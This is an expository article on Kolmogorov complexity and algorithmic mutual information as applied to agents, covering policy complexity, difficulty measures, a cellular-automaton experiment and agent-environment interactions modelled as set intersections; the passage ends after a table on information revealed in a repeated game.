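# The Kolmogorov complexity of agents and the information they share with their environments

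## What do Kolmogorov complexity and mutual information measure?

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed the idea in the 1960s. The resulting field, algorithmic information theory, treats information as a property of single objects, such as a text, a number, a set or a procedure. The measure applies to agents because a procedure for making decisions is also such an object. One can then ask how long the shortest program for a successful agent has to be, and how much of that program is information about the environment in which the agent succeeds. In *An Information Theoretic Representation of Agent Dynamics as Set Intersections*, Epstein and Betke (2011) proved that if some agent succeeds in an environment, then so does an agent whose complexity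 is at most the information that the first agent shares with the environment, up to small error terms. Other results set a minimum on what a successful agent must contain.

An agent and its environment interact in a loop. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a perception. Epstein and Betke take this loop from Marcus Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence. They split each perception into an observation and a reward, which is a number between zero and some fixed maximum. The agent's policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on everything it has perceived so far. The environment may be random, in which case it is a probability distribution over perceptions, given the actions. The agent's value is the total reward it can expect over a fixed number of cycles, called the horizon. In their chess example, Peter is the agent and Magnus is the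 environment. Each perception is a move by Magnus, and the reward is 1 if Peter wins within the horizon and 0 otherwise. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) uses a similar loop for a regulator and the world whose output it tries to stabilize.

### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and halt. A universal machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. The strings consist of zeros and ones, which can encode numbers, game records and other programs. The program's running time does not affect K(x).

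Suppose we have three strings of 1,000 bits each. The first is all zeros, so a program for it can be "print 0, 1,000 times". The printing instruction is the same length however many zeros there are. The number 1,000 takes about 10 bits in ordinary binary and under 20 bits in a self-delimiting code, which shows where the number ends. On a convenient machine, the whole program is a few dozen bits long.

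The second string holds the first 1,000 binary digits of pi. It looks random, but a program can compute pi to any length, so describing the string takes the routine for pi plus the same 20 bits or so for the number 1,000. A hundred characters of ordinary code, at eight bits each, already take 800 bits and leave little saving, though a more compact language might reduce that to a few hundred. The saving is much larger for a million digits, which need the same routine and only about a dozen more bits.

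The third string records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. A program can always contain the string and print it, which takes 1,000 bits plus about 20 for the self-delimiting code and a little more for the print instruction. Almost certainly, no program that prints the string is noticeably shorter.

These figures use the "prefix" version of the measure, in which every program must mark its own end. Epstein and Betke use an older "plain" version, often written C(x), which doesn't have that requirement. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) shows that the two versions differ by at most order log n for strings of n bits. This difference is usually within the error terms of the theorems about agents, so K can stand for both.

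### Why most strings have no short program

The claim about coin flips rests on a count. There is one program of length zero, there are two of length 1, four of length 2, and so on. The number of programs shorter than n − c bits is therefore at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Fewer than 2^(n−c) programs are shorter than n − c bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, the share with K(x) < n − c is less than 2^(n−c) / 2^n = 2^(−c). Of all 1,000-bit strings, fewer than one in 1,024 have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string, and fewer than one in a million have one more than 20 bits shorter. Fair coin flips make every n-bit string equally likely, so these shares are also the probabilities of getting such a string by flipping a coin.

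The counting argument applies to any compression method, however clever. Shen asks why nobody should buy a program advertised to shrink every sufficiently long file to at most 90 per cent of its size. The program cannot work because there are too few short files for each long file to have its own. Simple objects are rare for the same reason, so any claim that a simple object with some useful property exists needs an argument.

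### Changing the machine

K(x) does depend on the choice of universal machine or, what comes to the same thing, on the programming language. The dependence has a limit that does not grow with x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the argument for LISP and Java. Somebody can write, in LISP, a compiler that turns Java programs into LISP programs. Put this compiler in front of the shortest Java program for x, and the result is a LISP program for x. Hence

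K_LISP(x) ≤ K_Java(x) + (length of the compiler),

and the same holds with the languages exchanged. The compiler is the same for every x, so the two measures never differ by more than a constant. This is the invariance theorem.

The constant in the invariance theorem, which bounds how much complexities measured on two machines can differ, can be arbitrarily large in practice, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces a remark by Kolmogorov that he expected the difference between reasonable machines to be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He thought this was good enough to speak of "the" complexity of *War and Peace*. The evidence since then is mixed. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) cites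 John Tromp's universal program in combinatory logic, a very minimal programming language, which takes only 425 bits, but it also offers a rough analogy that suggests constants between 10,000 and 100,000 bits.

A constant of that size would far exceed the length of a 1,000-bit string, so the figures for the zeros and for pi hold only on a machine suited to describing those strings. The theory is most reliable for how complexity grows as objects get larger. Some critics conclude that the choice of machine makes simplicity arbitrary.

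### Why no program computes K

Suppose some program could compute K(x) for every string x. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least m. The second program's length would be a fixed number of bits, c, plus roughly 2 log₂ m bits to write down m. If c is 5,000 and m is one million, the program is about 5,040 bits long, but it prints a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program computes K. The argument formalizes Berry's paradox, in which a short phrase defines the smallest number that has no short definition.

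K(x) can still be approximated from above. One way is to run all programs in parallel, watch for any that print x, and keep the length of the shortest one found so far. This estimate falls until it reaches K(x), but nobody can tell in general when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x, and no method can determine for every program whether it will halt. An ordinary compressor such as gzip gives upper estimates much faster.

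Lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity are much harder to prove than upper bounds. Chaitin showed that any formal theory whose theorems are all true can prove "K(x) is greater than n" only for n below some limit that depends on the theory. According to Shen, the limit for the usual foundations of mathematics is at most about 100,000. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has complexity above 100,000, but those foundations are not enough to prove it.

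### Information that two objects share

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine also receives y free of charge. It can exceed K(x) by at most a constant, since a program may ignore y. It is close to zero when y contains x in some easily readable form. The drop from K(x) to K(x|y) is the algorithmic mutual information:

I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x|y).

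It counts the bits that y saves in a description of x.

Suppose that x and y are both 1,000 bits long and begin with the same 300 coin flips, and each continues with 700 flips of its own. K(x) is about 1,000 bits. Given y, a program can copy the first 300 bits of y and then print the other 700 bits of x from its own text, so K(x|y) is about 700 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 300 bits. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines mutual information as K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), which gives the same result. A description of both strings together needs the 300 shared flips and two sets of 700, or 1,700 bits, and the counting argument makes a much shorter description very unlikely. The mutual information is then about 1,000 + 1,000 − 1,700 = 300 bits.

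Mutual information differs from resemblance. Two independent strings of 1,000 coin flips agree in about 500 places, but they share almost no information because neither helps describe the other. Two strings of 1,000 zeros agree everywhere but share only a few dozen bits, because each string's complexity is only a few dozen bits. In general, I(x:y) cannot exceed the complexity of either object by more than the error terms.

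In the example, x tells as much about y as y tells about x. This holds for any two strings, up to a logarithmic error, and the reason is less obvious than the example suggests. It comes from a chain rule, K(x,y) ≈ K(y) + K(x|y). One half of the rule is easy: a description of y followed by a description of x given y is a description of the pair. For the other half Shen uses a count:

1. Let a be the complexity of the pair (x,y), and list all pairs of complexity at most a. There are at most about 2^a of them.
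2. Suppose that about 2^b of the listed pairs have y as their second member. Someone who has y can then identify x by its place among them, so K(x|y) is at most about b.
3. Strings with that many partners are scarce. There can be at most 2^a / 2^b = 2^(a−b) of them, so y's place among these strings identifies it, and K(y) is at most about a − b.
4. The two costs add up to no more than a.

The logarithmic error comes from having to state a and b. In the example of the shared coin flips, a is 1,700 and b is 700, which leaves 1,000 bits for y, as it should. Exchanging x and y in the same argument gives K(x,y) ≈ K(x) + K(y|x). Setting the two expressions for K(x,y) equal and rearranging gives K(x) − K(x|y) ≈ K(y) − K(y|x). The error shrinks to a constant if the machine receives the shortest program for y instead of y itself.

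### Processing does not create information

Leonid Levin first observed that computation cannot manufacture information about something else. Let f be a computable function, and write K(f) for the length of the shortest program that computes it. Whoever has x can compute f(x) at a cost of K(f) bits and then use f(x) to help describe y. So K(y|x) is at most K(y|f(x)) + K(f), give or take the error terms. Subtract both sides from K(y), and the result is

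I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + K(f).

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves a version with only a constant error.

In the earlier example of two strings that share 300 flips, reversing x or swapping its zeros and ones leaves it with about 300 bits of information about y. A function can increase that amount only if it contains the extra information itself. For example, a function f could keep the first 300 bits of its input and append the last 700 bits of y, which are stored in its code. Then f(x) equals y, and the mutual information rises from 300 to 1,000 bits. As the inequality requires, f is about 700 bits long.

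Randomness can get around the rule only by luck. A computation that tosses coins gains d bits of information about y with probability of order 2^(−d). For example, guessing 20 of the missing flips succeeds about once in a million attempts.

### Shannon's measure needs a probability distribution

Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 also measures information by the length of descriptions, but it starts from a source that emits messages with known probabilities. The entropy of a random variable X,

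H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x),

is the average number of bits per message under the best code for that source, to within one bit. Shannon's mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the average saving when the receiver already knows Y.

Entropy is an average over a source's messages, so it can be much higher or lower than the Kolmogorov complexity of any one of them. If a source emits all 1,000-bit strings with equal probability, Shannon's code uses 1,000 bits for the string of zeros, although a program of a few dozen bits could print it. A source that chooses between two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, even if each message is a thousand-page book of coin flips, which almost certainly has a very high Kolmogorov complexity.

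For a simple source, the two theories still agree on average. Let P be a computable distribution and K(P) the length of the shortest program that computes it. Up to a constant, the average of K(x) under P lies between H(X) and H(X) + K(P), and the average of I(x:y) over pairs lies between I(X;Y) − K(P) and I(X;Y) + 2K(P). For the two strings with a common beginning, Shannon's mutual information is exactly 300 bits, and K(P) is small because the rule "toss 300 shared coins, then 700 for each string" is short.

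Shannon mutual information I(X;Y) is undefined without a joint distribution, and one particular agent in one particular environment has none unless somebody supplies it. Algorithmic mutual information I(x:y) is defined even without one, which is its main attraction for a theory of agents. However, no program can compute I(x:y) in general.

### The universal prior

Programs can also be used to assign probabilities to strings. If a universal prefix machine reads fair coin tosses as its program, the tosses spell out a given program of L bits with probability 2^(−L). The universal prior m(x) is the probability that the machine prints x and halts. No complete program is the beginning of another, so the tosses can spell out at most one, and m(x) is the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that output x. Simple strings get most of the weight. If the shortest program for 1,000 zeros has 50 bits, the machine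 prints them with a probability of at least 2^(−50), while 1,000 tosses of a fair coin produce them with a probability of 2^(−1000).

For any computable distribution P, P(x) is at most 2^(K(P)) times the prior m(x), up to a constant factor. P can therefore put much more weight on a string than m does only if P is itself complicated.

The coding theorem, due to Levin, ties the prior to complexity:

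−log m(x) = K(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that stays below some constant for every x. That m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)) is plain, since the shortest program alone contributes that much. The surprising half is that all the longer programs together add no more than a constant factor. Shen's proof runs every program in parallel and keeps a tally for each string of the probability collected so far. Each time the tally for x passes another power of two, the procedure reserves a new codeword for x, about as long as minus the logarithm of the tally. Each tally at least doubles between reservations and the final tallies sum to at most 1, so there is always room for the codewords, provided that each is a couple of bits longer than the tally suggests. The last codeword reserved for x is a description of about −log m(x) bits.

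An object with many long descriptions must therefore also have a shorter one. If 2^k different programs of length L all print x, they contribute 2^k × 2^(−L) to m(x), so K(x) is at most L − k plus a constant. For example, if a million different 500-bit programs print the same string, that string also has a program of about 480 bits, even if nobody has found it.

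## What does it mean for an agent to be simple, and can it be measured?

Many programs can produce the same behaviour, so "the complexity of an agent" is ambiguous until we specify what the shortest program must output. It could be the agent's sequence of actions, its policy, the particular program that runs it, or the contents of its memory after some experience. The complexities of these objects can differ enormously.

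Suppose an environment shows the agent one bit from a long record of coin flips in each cycle and rewards the agent for repeating it. After 1,000 cycles, the best sequence of actions is a record of 1,000 coin flips, with a complexity of about 1,000 bits. But the policy, "copy what you see", takes only a few instructions. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (José Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives an example of this kind. A programmer could write the same policy in a million lines of code, most of which do nothing, without making the policy any less simple. If the agent also keeps a log of what it sees, its memory grows by one bit per cycle.

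The theorems about agents mostly concern the policy. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines the complexity of a discrete function as the length of the shortest program that computes it, and a policy is such a function. The length of any program that computes the policy is an upper bound on its complexity, because the shortest program cannot be longer.

Hernández-Orallo (2015) points out in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* that a program that can modify itself could become extremely short by moving all its code into memory, so he measures the program as it was before the evaluation began. The program length a task requires also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. To reproduce a long fixed text on the first attempt, the agent's program must contain the text, but with repeated attempts a short program can copy it from the previous attempt.

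### A table and a rule

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a table can describe any policy that chooses an action based only on the current state. Naming one of four actions takes 2 bits, so a table for 10 states takes 20 bits. There are 4^10 = 2^20 = 1,048,576 such policies, one for each possible table.

Some policies have a description shorter than the table. "Always take the first action" takes two bits to name the action and a few more to indicate that it applies everywhere. Exceptions make the rule longer. Thirty policies take the first action in all states but one, so specifying one of them takes about 5 more bits. With five exceptions, there are 61,236 policies, and specifying one takes about 16 more bits. Once the bits that describe the kind of rule are included, this saves almost nothing over the table.

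A policy can also be simple because of where it switches actions. If the 10 states lie in a row and the policy changes action once along the row, there are 9 places for the switch and 12 ordered pairs of actions. That makes 108 policies, so picking one takes about 7 bits. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the general case. It defines a policy's description length as the fewest bits that encode the policy within a chosen class of codes. Under the paper's structural assumptions, this length is asymptotically equivalent to the number of bits needed to describe the boundaries between regions where the policy takes different actions.

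Most policies have no such structure. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the counting argument to show that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. The same bound holds for policies, so at most 1,024 of the million or so policies have a description of 10 bits or fewer, and at least seven in eight need 18 bits or more. A random choice among the tables would almost never produce a policy with a 5-bit description, so if a policy chosen for its high reward has one, its simplicity reflects the environment.

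These numbers are for a code designed for this problem, with the 10 states and 4 actions built in. On a general-purpose machine, a constant of a few hundred bits would be much larger than the difference between 20 bits and 5. With a million states, however, the table takes two million bits and "always take the first action" is still short, so the table's description is much longer on any reasonable machine.

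Tables grow even faster when the policy depends on the whole history. If each observation is one bit, there are about two million possible histories of up to 20 observations, so a table with one binary action for each takes about two million bits. But the rule "copy the last observation" stays the same length for any number of cycles.

### Running time is free

Perfect chess has a low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program could play it. The program would need only the rules and an instruction to search every continuation to the end of the game. No computer could finish that search for the first move, but K depends only on the program's length, not its running time.

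Hernández-Orallo illustrates the effect with a task that researchers have given to dolphins, sea lions and many other animals. The agent sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. One policy samples random points in each panel, estimates how much of the panel is dark, and chooses the lighter one. It scores 0.8675 out of 1 with 100 points per panel, 0.8495 with 50, 0.746 with 10, and 0.575 with one. The number of points hardly affects the program's length, so if we measure only length, we may as well use an enormous number of points. Likewise, the shortest program for addition may count up one at a time, and the shortest Sudoku solver may try every possible grid.

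A measure due to Levin, Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt = min (L + log₂ S),

where L is the length of an acceptable program and S the number of steps it takes. The logarithm comes from the cost of searching for the program. Somebody who tries programs in order of length goes through about 2^L of them before reaching one of length L. If each runs for S steps, the total is 2^L × S steps, and the logarithm of that is L + log₂ S. Doubling the running time therefore costs one bit, and making the program a thousand times slower costs about ten. Under Kt, the sampling policy for the dots should use only a few points.

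Another remedy is to consider only programs that run within set limits on time and memory. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* uses this version, which is computable and falls towards K as the limits are relaxed. When a result about agents uses plain K, it sets no such limits, so an agent that counts as simple may be impossible to run.

### The simplest policy that does best

Psychologists usually estimate how difficult a test question is from the results of people who have already taken it. Hernández-Orallo wanted a measure that doesn't depend on a particular population, and that would also work for animals and machines. He defined the best-policy difficulty of an environment μ as

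ħ(μ) = min { K(π) : the policy π earns the maximum reward in μ }.

An environment is easy by this measure if some simple policy does as well there as any policy can.

A complex environment can therefore be easy. The record of coin flips in the copying example may be a million bits long, and the best policy still takes a few instructions. The reverse has a limit. For a deterministic, computable environment that runs for t cycles,

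ħ(μ) ≤ K(μ) + K(t) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on μ or t. The proof constructs an agent. Its program contains a full description of the environment, including any other agents in it, and the number t. It simulates every possible course of action for t cycles, picks one with the highest total reward and carries it out. Its length is the cost of the two descriptions plus a fixed amount for the search, and the simplest best policy cannot be more complex than this one. Epstein and Betke's bound can be much lower, because it counts only the information that a successful agent shares with the environment.

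One could also define difficulty by the simplest sequence of actions that earns the maximum reward. Hernández-Orallo considered this but preferred to use policies, partly because the copying example would rate as extremely hard if judged by the correct actions, which are incompressible. Action sequences also get longer with every cycle, while a policy stays finite however long the episode lasts. And two agents can take the same actions in one environment even if their policies differ greatly in complexity, so the actions don't identify the agent.

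The best-policy difficulty has its own weakness because it considers only the very best policies. Hernández-Orallo gave an example where the maximum reward requires a policy of complexity 30, but a policy of complexity 14 does almost as well. Most people would call that environment easier than a difficulty of 30 suggests. In 2015 he therefore defined difficulty as the length of the shortest acceptable policy, where a policy is acceptable if its expected score is within a chosen tolerance of the maximum.

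The 2013 paper has a different solution, based on search. The search draws policies at random, with probability proportional to 2^(−K(π)), so simpler policies are more likely to come up. The difficulty is log₂ N, where N is the number of draws needed for an even chance of finding a policy close enough to the best. "Close enough" again depends on a tolerance. At 25 per cent, a policy must cover at least three quarters of the distance from the average reward to the maximum. At zero tolerance, each draw finds the simplest optimal policy with probability about 2^(−ħ), so about 2^ħ draws are enough and the difficulty is at most about ħ. It can be lower if many policies achieve the maximum reward.

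### An experiment with cellular automata

Hernández-Orallo tested these measures in very small worlds built from elementary cellular automata. Such an automaton is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, and some produce intricate patterns. He used a ring of 21 cells that started with alternating zeros and ones, and placed an agent on the middle cell.

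In each cycle, the agent sees the bits in its own cell and the cells to its left and right. It then takes one of 12 actions, each combining a move (stay, left or right) with an operation on its cell's value (keep it, flip it, set it to 0 or set it to 1). Next the automaton updates all the cells, and the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the 1s around it. The adjacent cells count a quarter each, the next two an eighth each, and so on. The agent's score is its reward over 300 cycles.

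He wrote the policies in APL, a purpose-built language with six instructions. Two move a pointer back or forward through the record of past observations. Two change the agent's movement by adding either 1 or the bit under the pointer to a counter. The last two do the same to a second counter, which determines what the agent does to its cell. The counters start at "stay" and "keep" and wrap around at the end of the list of options. For example, a program that adds 1 to the movement counter makes the agent walk to the right forever, and one that adds 1 to the other counter three times makes it stay put and always write a 1.

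The main experiment used 2,000 policies. One hundred were random walks, which APL cannot express, and the other 1,900 were random APL programs of 1 to 20 instructions, about 95 of each length. To estimate the programs' complexity, Hernández-Orallo first removed redundant instructions, such as a step back followed by a step forward. He then compressed the result with a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, and subtracted the compressed size of an empty program. The estimates ran from 0 to 20, in units of about 2.6 bits, because there are six instructions to choose from.

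He tried the policies on rules 184, 110, 122 and 164. Each policy started with the original row of cells in the "fresh" condition, and with the row left by the previous policy in the "chained" condition. He then repeated the chained condition with 9,500 APL programs. In this table, the rewards come from the fresh condition, and the last three columns give the estimated complexity of the simplest policy with the highest reward found.

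| Rule | Mean reward | Best reward | Simplest best, fresh | Simplest best, chained | Simplest best, chained, 9,500 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 110 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 122 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 164 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 11 | 7 | 7 |

Reward distributions differed greatly between the rules. Under rule 184, rewards ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 and formed clusters, with hardly any policies between 0.8 and 0.9. Under rules 110 and 122, rewards formed a single hump around the average. Under rule 164, most policies earned very little, and in the chained condition the mean fell to 0.06, apparently because many policies left the row with few ones and later policies could not recover. The random walks scored close to one another under every rule, so their scores showed almost none of this structure.

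More complex policies were not better on average. The rank correlation between complexity and reward in the fresh condition was between 0.03 and 0.17. The best reward found at or below a given complexity did rise with complexity, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.94, but some positive correlation is guaranteed because the best reward cannot fall as more policies are included.

Hernández-Orallo found the best-policy difficulty unstable and the difficulty based on random draws more robust. For rule 110, the best-policy difficulty went from 3 to 7 when the policies ran in a chain, and to 15 with the larger sample. At a tolerance of 5 per cent, the larger sample moved the difficulty based on random draws only from 4.33 to 4.44 for rule 184 and from 7.91 to 8.49 for rule 122. But a tolerance does not help much if the search has not yet come near the maximum. For rule 110, the value at 25 per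 cent tolerance jumped from 3.10 to 8.87 because the larger sample contained a policy with a reward of 0.81, where the previous best was 0.74. This raised the threshold to about 0.75, which no policy in the smaller sample had reached.

The experiment supports the choice to look at policies more clearly than it supports any particular number. The general bound from the environment's complexity was useless here, since Hernández-Orallo thought it hard to describe the environment in less than a few thousand bits, while a 20-instruction policy takes about 52. The complexity of the patterns that the automata produce when left alone didn't predict difficulty either. Earlier studies had ranked the rules 164, 184, 122, 110, from simplest pattern to most complex. From easiest to hardest, the order was 184, 122, 164, 110 at zero tolerance and 110, 184, 122, 164 at 25 per cent tolerance. Four rules are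 too few to rule out a weaker relationship. He also found that more complex action sequences did not go with higher maximum rewards.

The setting is narrow in other ways. APL has no loops and is far from universal, so a policy that is complicated in APL may be short in an ordinary programming language. All the runs began from the same row of cells. There are about 3.7 × 10^15 APL programs of 20 instructions, so the "best" policy is only the best of a tiny sample. In *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) later adapted the setting to cover all policies up to a certain size, but he used it to study a different question, whether agents that do well on some tasks also do well on others.

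### What practical estimates establish

A file compressor gives an upper bound on the complexity of a policy. If an agent's program compresses to 5,000 bits, then those bits, the decompressor and an instruction to run the result together make up a program for the same policy. Exhibiting a short program therefore proves that an agent is simple, but a failure to compress doesn't prove that it is complex, because there may be a pattern that the compressor doesn't detect. For example, a policy for a million states could take its actions from the binary digits of pi. An ordinary compressor would hardly shrink the table of two million bits, although a short program generates it.

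More computing time doesn't remove the difficulty. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows that for any fixed running time and any margin of error, a search for shorter programs will still overestimate the complexity of infinitely many strings by at least that margin.

Vitányi nevertheless defends using compressors on natural data. If the data contain no disguised mathematical constructions such as pi, and mainly have regularities that a good compressor can find, then the compressed length should be not much above the true complexity. This assumption about where the data came from is plausible for text or genomes. It is harder to justify for the policy of an agent that may contain a search procedure or a random number generator, because a compressor may find no pattern in the output of either.

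Compressors are also of little use for very short strings, since their own overhead can exceed any saving. For these, some researchers use the coding theorem in reverse and infer K(x) from the probability that a random program prints x. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) estimates this probability by covering all 22^10 (about 27 trillion) Turing machines with 5 states and 2 symbols and recording how often each string appears as output. The results include all strings shorter than 12 bits and most of those from 12 to 16 bits, so even the 20-bit table for 10 states and 4 actions is outside their range. There are about 3,600 times as many 6-state machines, and *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) notes that these already require sampling or a partial enumeration.

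Vitányi considers these tables problematic. The usual proof of the coding theorem involves a constant much larger than 100 bits, while the complexities in the tables are below about 20, so the error may exceed the quantity being estimated. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) acknowledges that the invariance theorem gives no reason to expect the tables and K to rank short strings in the same order, but reports that the estimates correlate strongly with those of compressors for strings of a few hundred to about a thousand bits, where both methods apply. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* made a similar comparison for short strings by joining many of them before compression. Such agreement is some evidence that the tables rank strings sensibly, but it doesn't make their values bounds on K, because both methods can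 miss the same short program.

### Recent measures of policy complexity

Much recent work on "policy complexity" measures something other than program length. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the Shannon mutual information between states and actions, which measures how strongly the action depends on the state, and trains agents with a penalty on this quantity. If there are 1,000 equally frequent states and a policy cycles through four actions from one state to the next, the mutual information is 2 bits. A policy that assigns the four actions to the same states at random also has about 2 bits, but its shortest description is about 2,000 bits long, whereas the cycle can be written in a line of code. The penalty makes an agent ignore distinctions between states, but this need not make its program short.

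*Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a measure from physics that assigns zero complexity to both a fully random policy and a deterministic one. By that measure, all of the million tables for 10 states and 4 actions are equally simple. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) penalises the description length of the agent's action sequences, given its representations of the states, to make its behaviour predictable. This is closer to the complexity of the actions than to that of the policy, but conditioning on what the agent perceives avoids the absurd result in the copying example.

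The most direct upper bound on the complexity of a neural network agent is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one, plus the length of the code that runs the network. A language model with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each needs 128 billion bits for its parameters. Its true complexity could be far lower, and nobody can compute how much lower.

The change that training makes to an existing model can be bounded much more tightly. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve the answers that a version of the language model Qwen2.5, with about eight billion parameters, gave to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They froze the original parameters and trained only 13 new numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total, and the model reached 91 per cent accuracy. According to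 *How Low Can You Go* (2026), so few numbers can affect the whole network because each one sets the strength of a fixed random change, and all the adapted parts of the network share the same 13 numbers.

This means the conditional complexity K(new policy | old model) is at most 208 bits plus the length of the code that applies the changes and regenerates the random matrices. The bound depends on how the model was trained. With supervised training on worked examples, Morris and colleagues needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance. They may have missed a smaller update that would have worked, since failing to find a short description does not prove that none exists. The 208 bits also exclude what the model had already learned, which remains in the 128 billion bits of the original parameters.

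## How much do an agent and its environment reveal to each other by interacting?

An agent chooses actions by a policy, and an environment returns perceptions by a rule. Epstein and Betke make the two comparable by describing each as a set of interactions. An interaction is a string that records everything the agent and the environment do over a fixed number of cycles. The agent's set contains every interaction in which its actions follow its policy, whatever the environment does. Likewise, the environment's set contains every interaction in which its perceptions follow its rule, whatever the agent does. The interactions that can occur when the two meet are those in both sets.

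### A game with one possible outcome

In two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, an agent always plays rock (R). Its opponent, the environment, plays paper (P) in the first round and in the second copies the agent's first move. The two rounds can go 81 ways. The agent's policy fixes its own moves but allows any of the opponent's three moves in each round, so the agent's set contains 3 × 3 = 9 records. The opponent's set also contains nine, one for each pair of moves by the agent. In this table, each bracket is a round, with the agent's move first.

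| Agent: always rock | Opponent: paper, then copy |
|---|---|
| (R,R)(R,R) | (R,P)(R,R) |
| (R,R)(R,P) | (R,P)(P,R) |
| (R,R)(R,S) | (R,P)(S,R) |
| (R,P)(R,R) | (P,P)(R,P) |
| (R,P)(R,P) | (P,P)(P,P) |
| (R,P)(R,S) | (P,P)(S,P) |
| (R,S)(R,R) | (S,P)(R,S) |
| (R,S)(R,P) | (S,P)(P,S) |
| (R,S)(R,S) | (S,P)(S,S) |

Only (R,P)(R,R) is in both columns, so it is the only game these two can play. Two deterministic players always have exactly one record in common, because their rules fix every move. If a player may choose between several moves, the two can have more than one record in common. In Epstein and Betke's chess example, Anatoly plays White and Boris plays Black, and each has a range of possible moves in any position. The intersection of their sets contains every game they could play against each other, without the games' probabilities.

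This description is the same whichever player is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out the same symmetry for agents and environments that act at random. Swapping the actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

The sets can be very large without being complex. Over 20 rounds, the agent that always plays rock has about 3.5 billion records, but a short program can list them all from the policy and the number of rounds. Conversely, the set determines what a deterministic agent does in every situation it could reach within those rounds, though not what its policy would do after a move the agent never makes. K(A), the complexity of the agent's set, is therefore close to the complexity of its policy up to the horizon, apart from the bits that state the horizon.

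### Turning reward into an intersection

To express success in the same way, Epstein and Betke choose a horizon of m cycles and a reward threshold τ. They then keep only the environment's successful records:

E = { records of m cycles with total reward ≥ τ and probability > 0 }.

If the agent's set has no record in common with E, the environment is too difficult for that agent at that threshold. In the chess game between Peter and Magnus, with τ = 1, the environment's set contains every game that Magnus could lose within m moves. Peter can beat Magnus if and only if Peter's set contains at least one of these games.

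An intersection guarantees that the agent reaches the threshold in a deterministic environment, where only one record can occur, but in a random environment it means only that the agent could reach it. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin 20 times, shows the agent each result, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent then names it correctly. An agent that repeats what it sees always gets a total reward of 20. An agent that always answers "heads" gets 20 only if every toss comes up heads, which happens about once in a million attempts. At τ = 20, both agents' sets intersect the environment's set, so both agents count as successful under this construction.

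Epstein and Betke also define a stricter set of records. A record belongs to it only if, at every cycle, the best possible continuation still has an expected total reward of at least some fraction of what an optimal agent could expect at the start. This excludes records in which the agent wastes its chance of a high reward, but a lucky record can still qualify, however improbable. Epstein's *Game Derandomization* (2024) uses the probability of winning instead of expected reward.

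### What one game reveals

Suppose that agent A and environment E produce the record x. Epstein and Betke define the information that A receives about E from x as

I(x:E|A) = K(x|A) − K(x|A,E).

K(x|A) is the number of bits needed to describe the game to somebody who already knows how A plays, and K(x|A,E) is the number needed if that person also knows how E plays. The difference is the number of bits that E's rule accounts for.

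In the rock-paper-scissors game, describing the opponent's two moves takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, and this description is unnecessary if both players are known. The error terms are far larger than that, so a longer game is more informative. Suppose each player chooses 0 or 1 in each of 1,000 rounds, and the agent always chooses 0. The table gives approximate values, in bits, for opponents with different rules.

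| Opponent's rule | K(x\|A) | K(x\|A,E) | I(x:E\|A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a fixed list of 1,000 coin flips | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Start with 0, then copy the agent's last move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a new coin in every round | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

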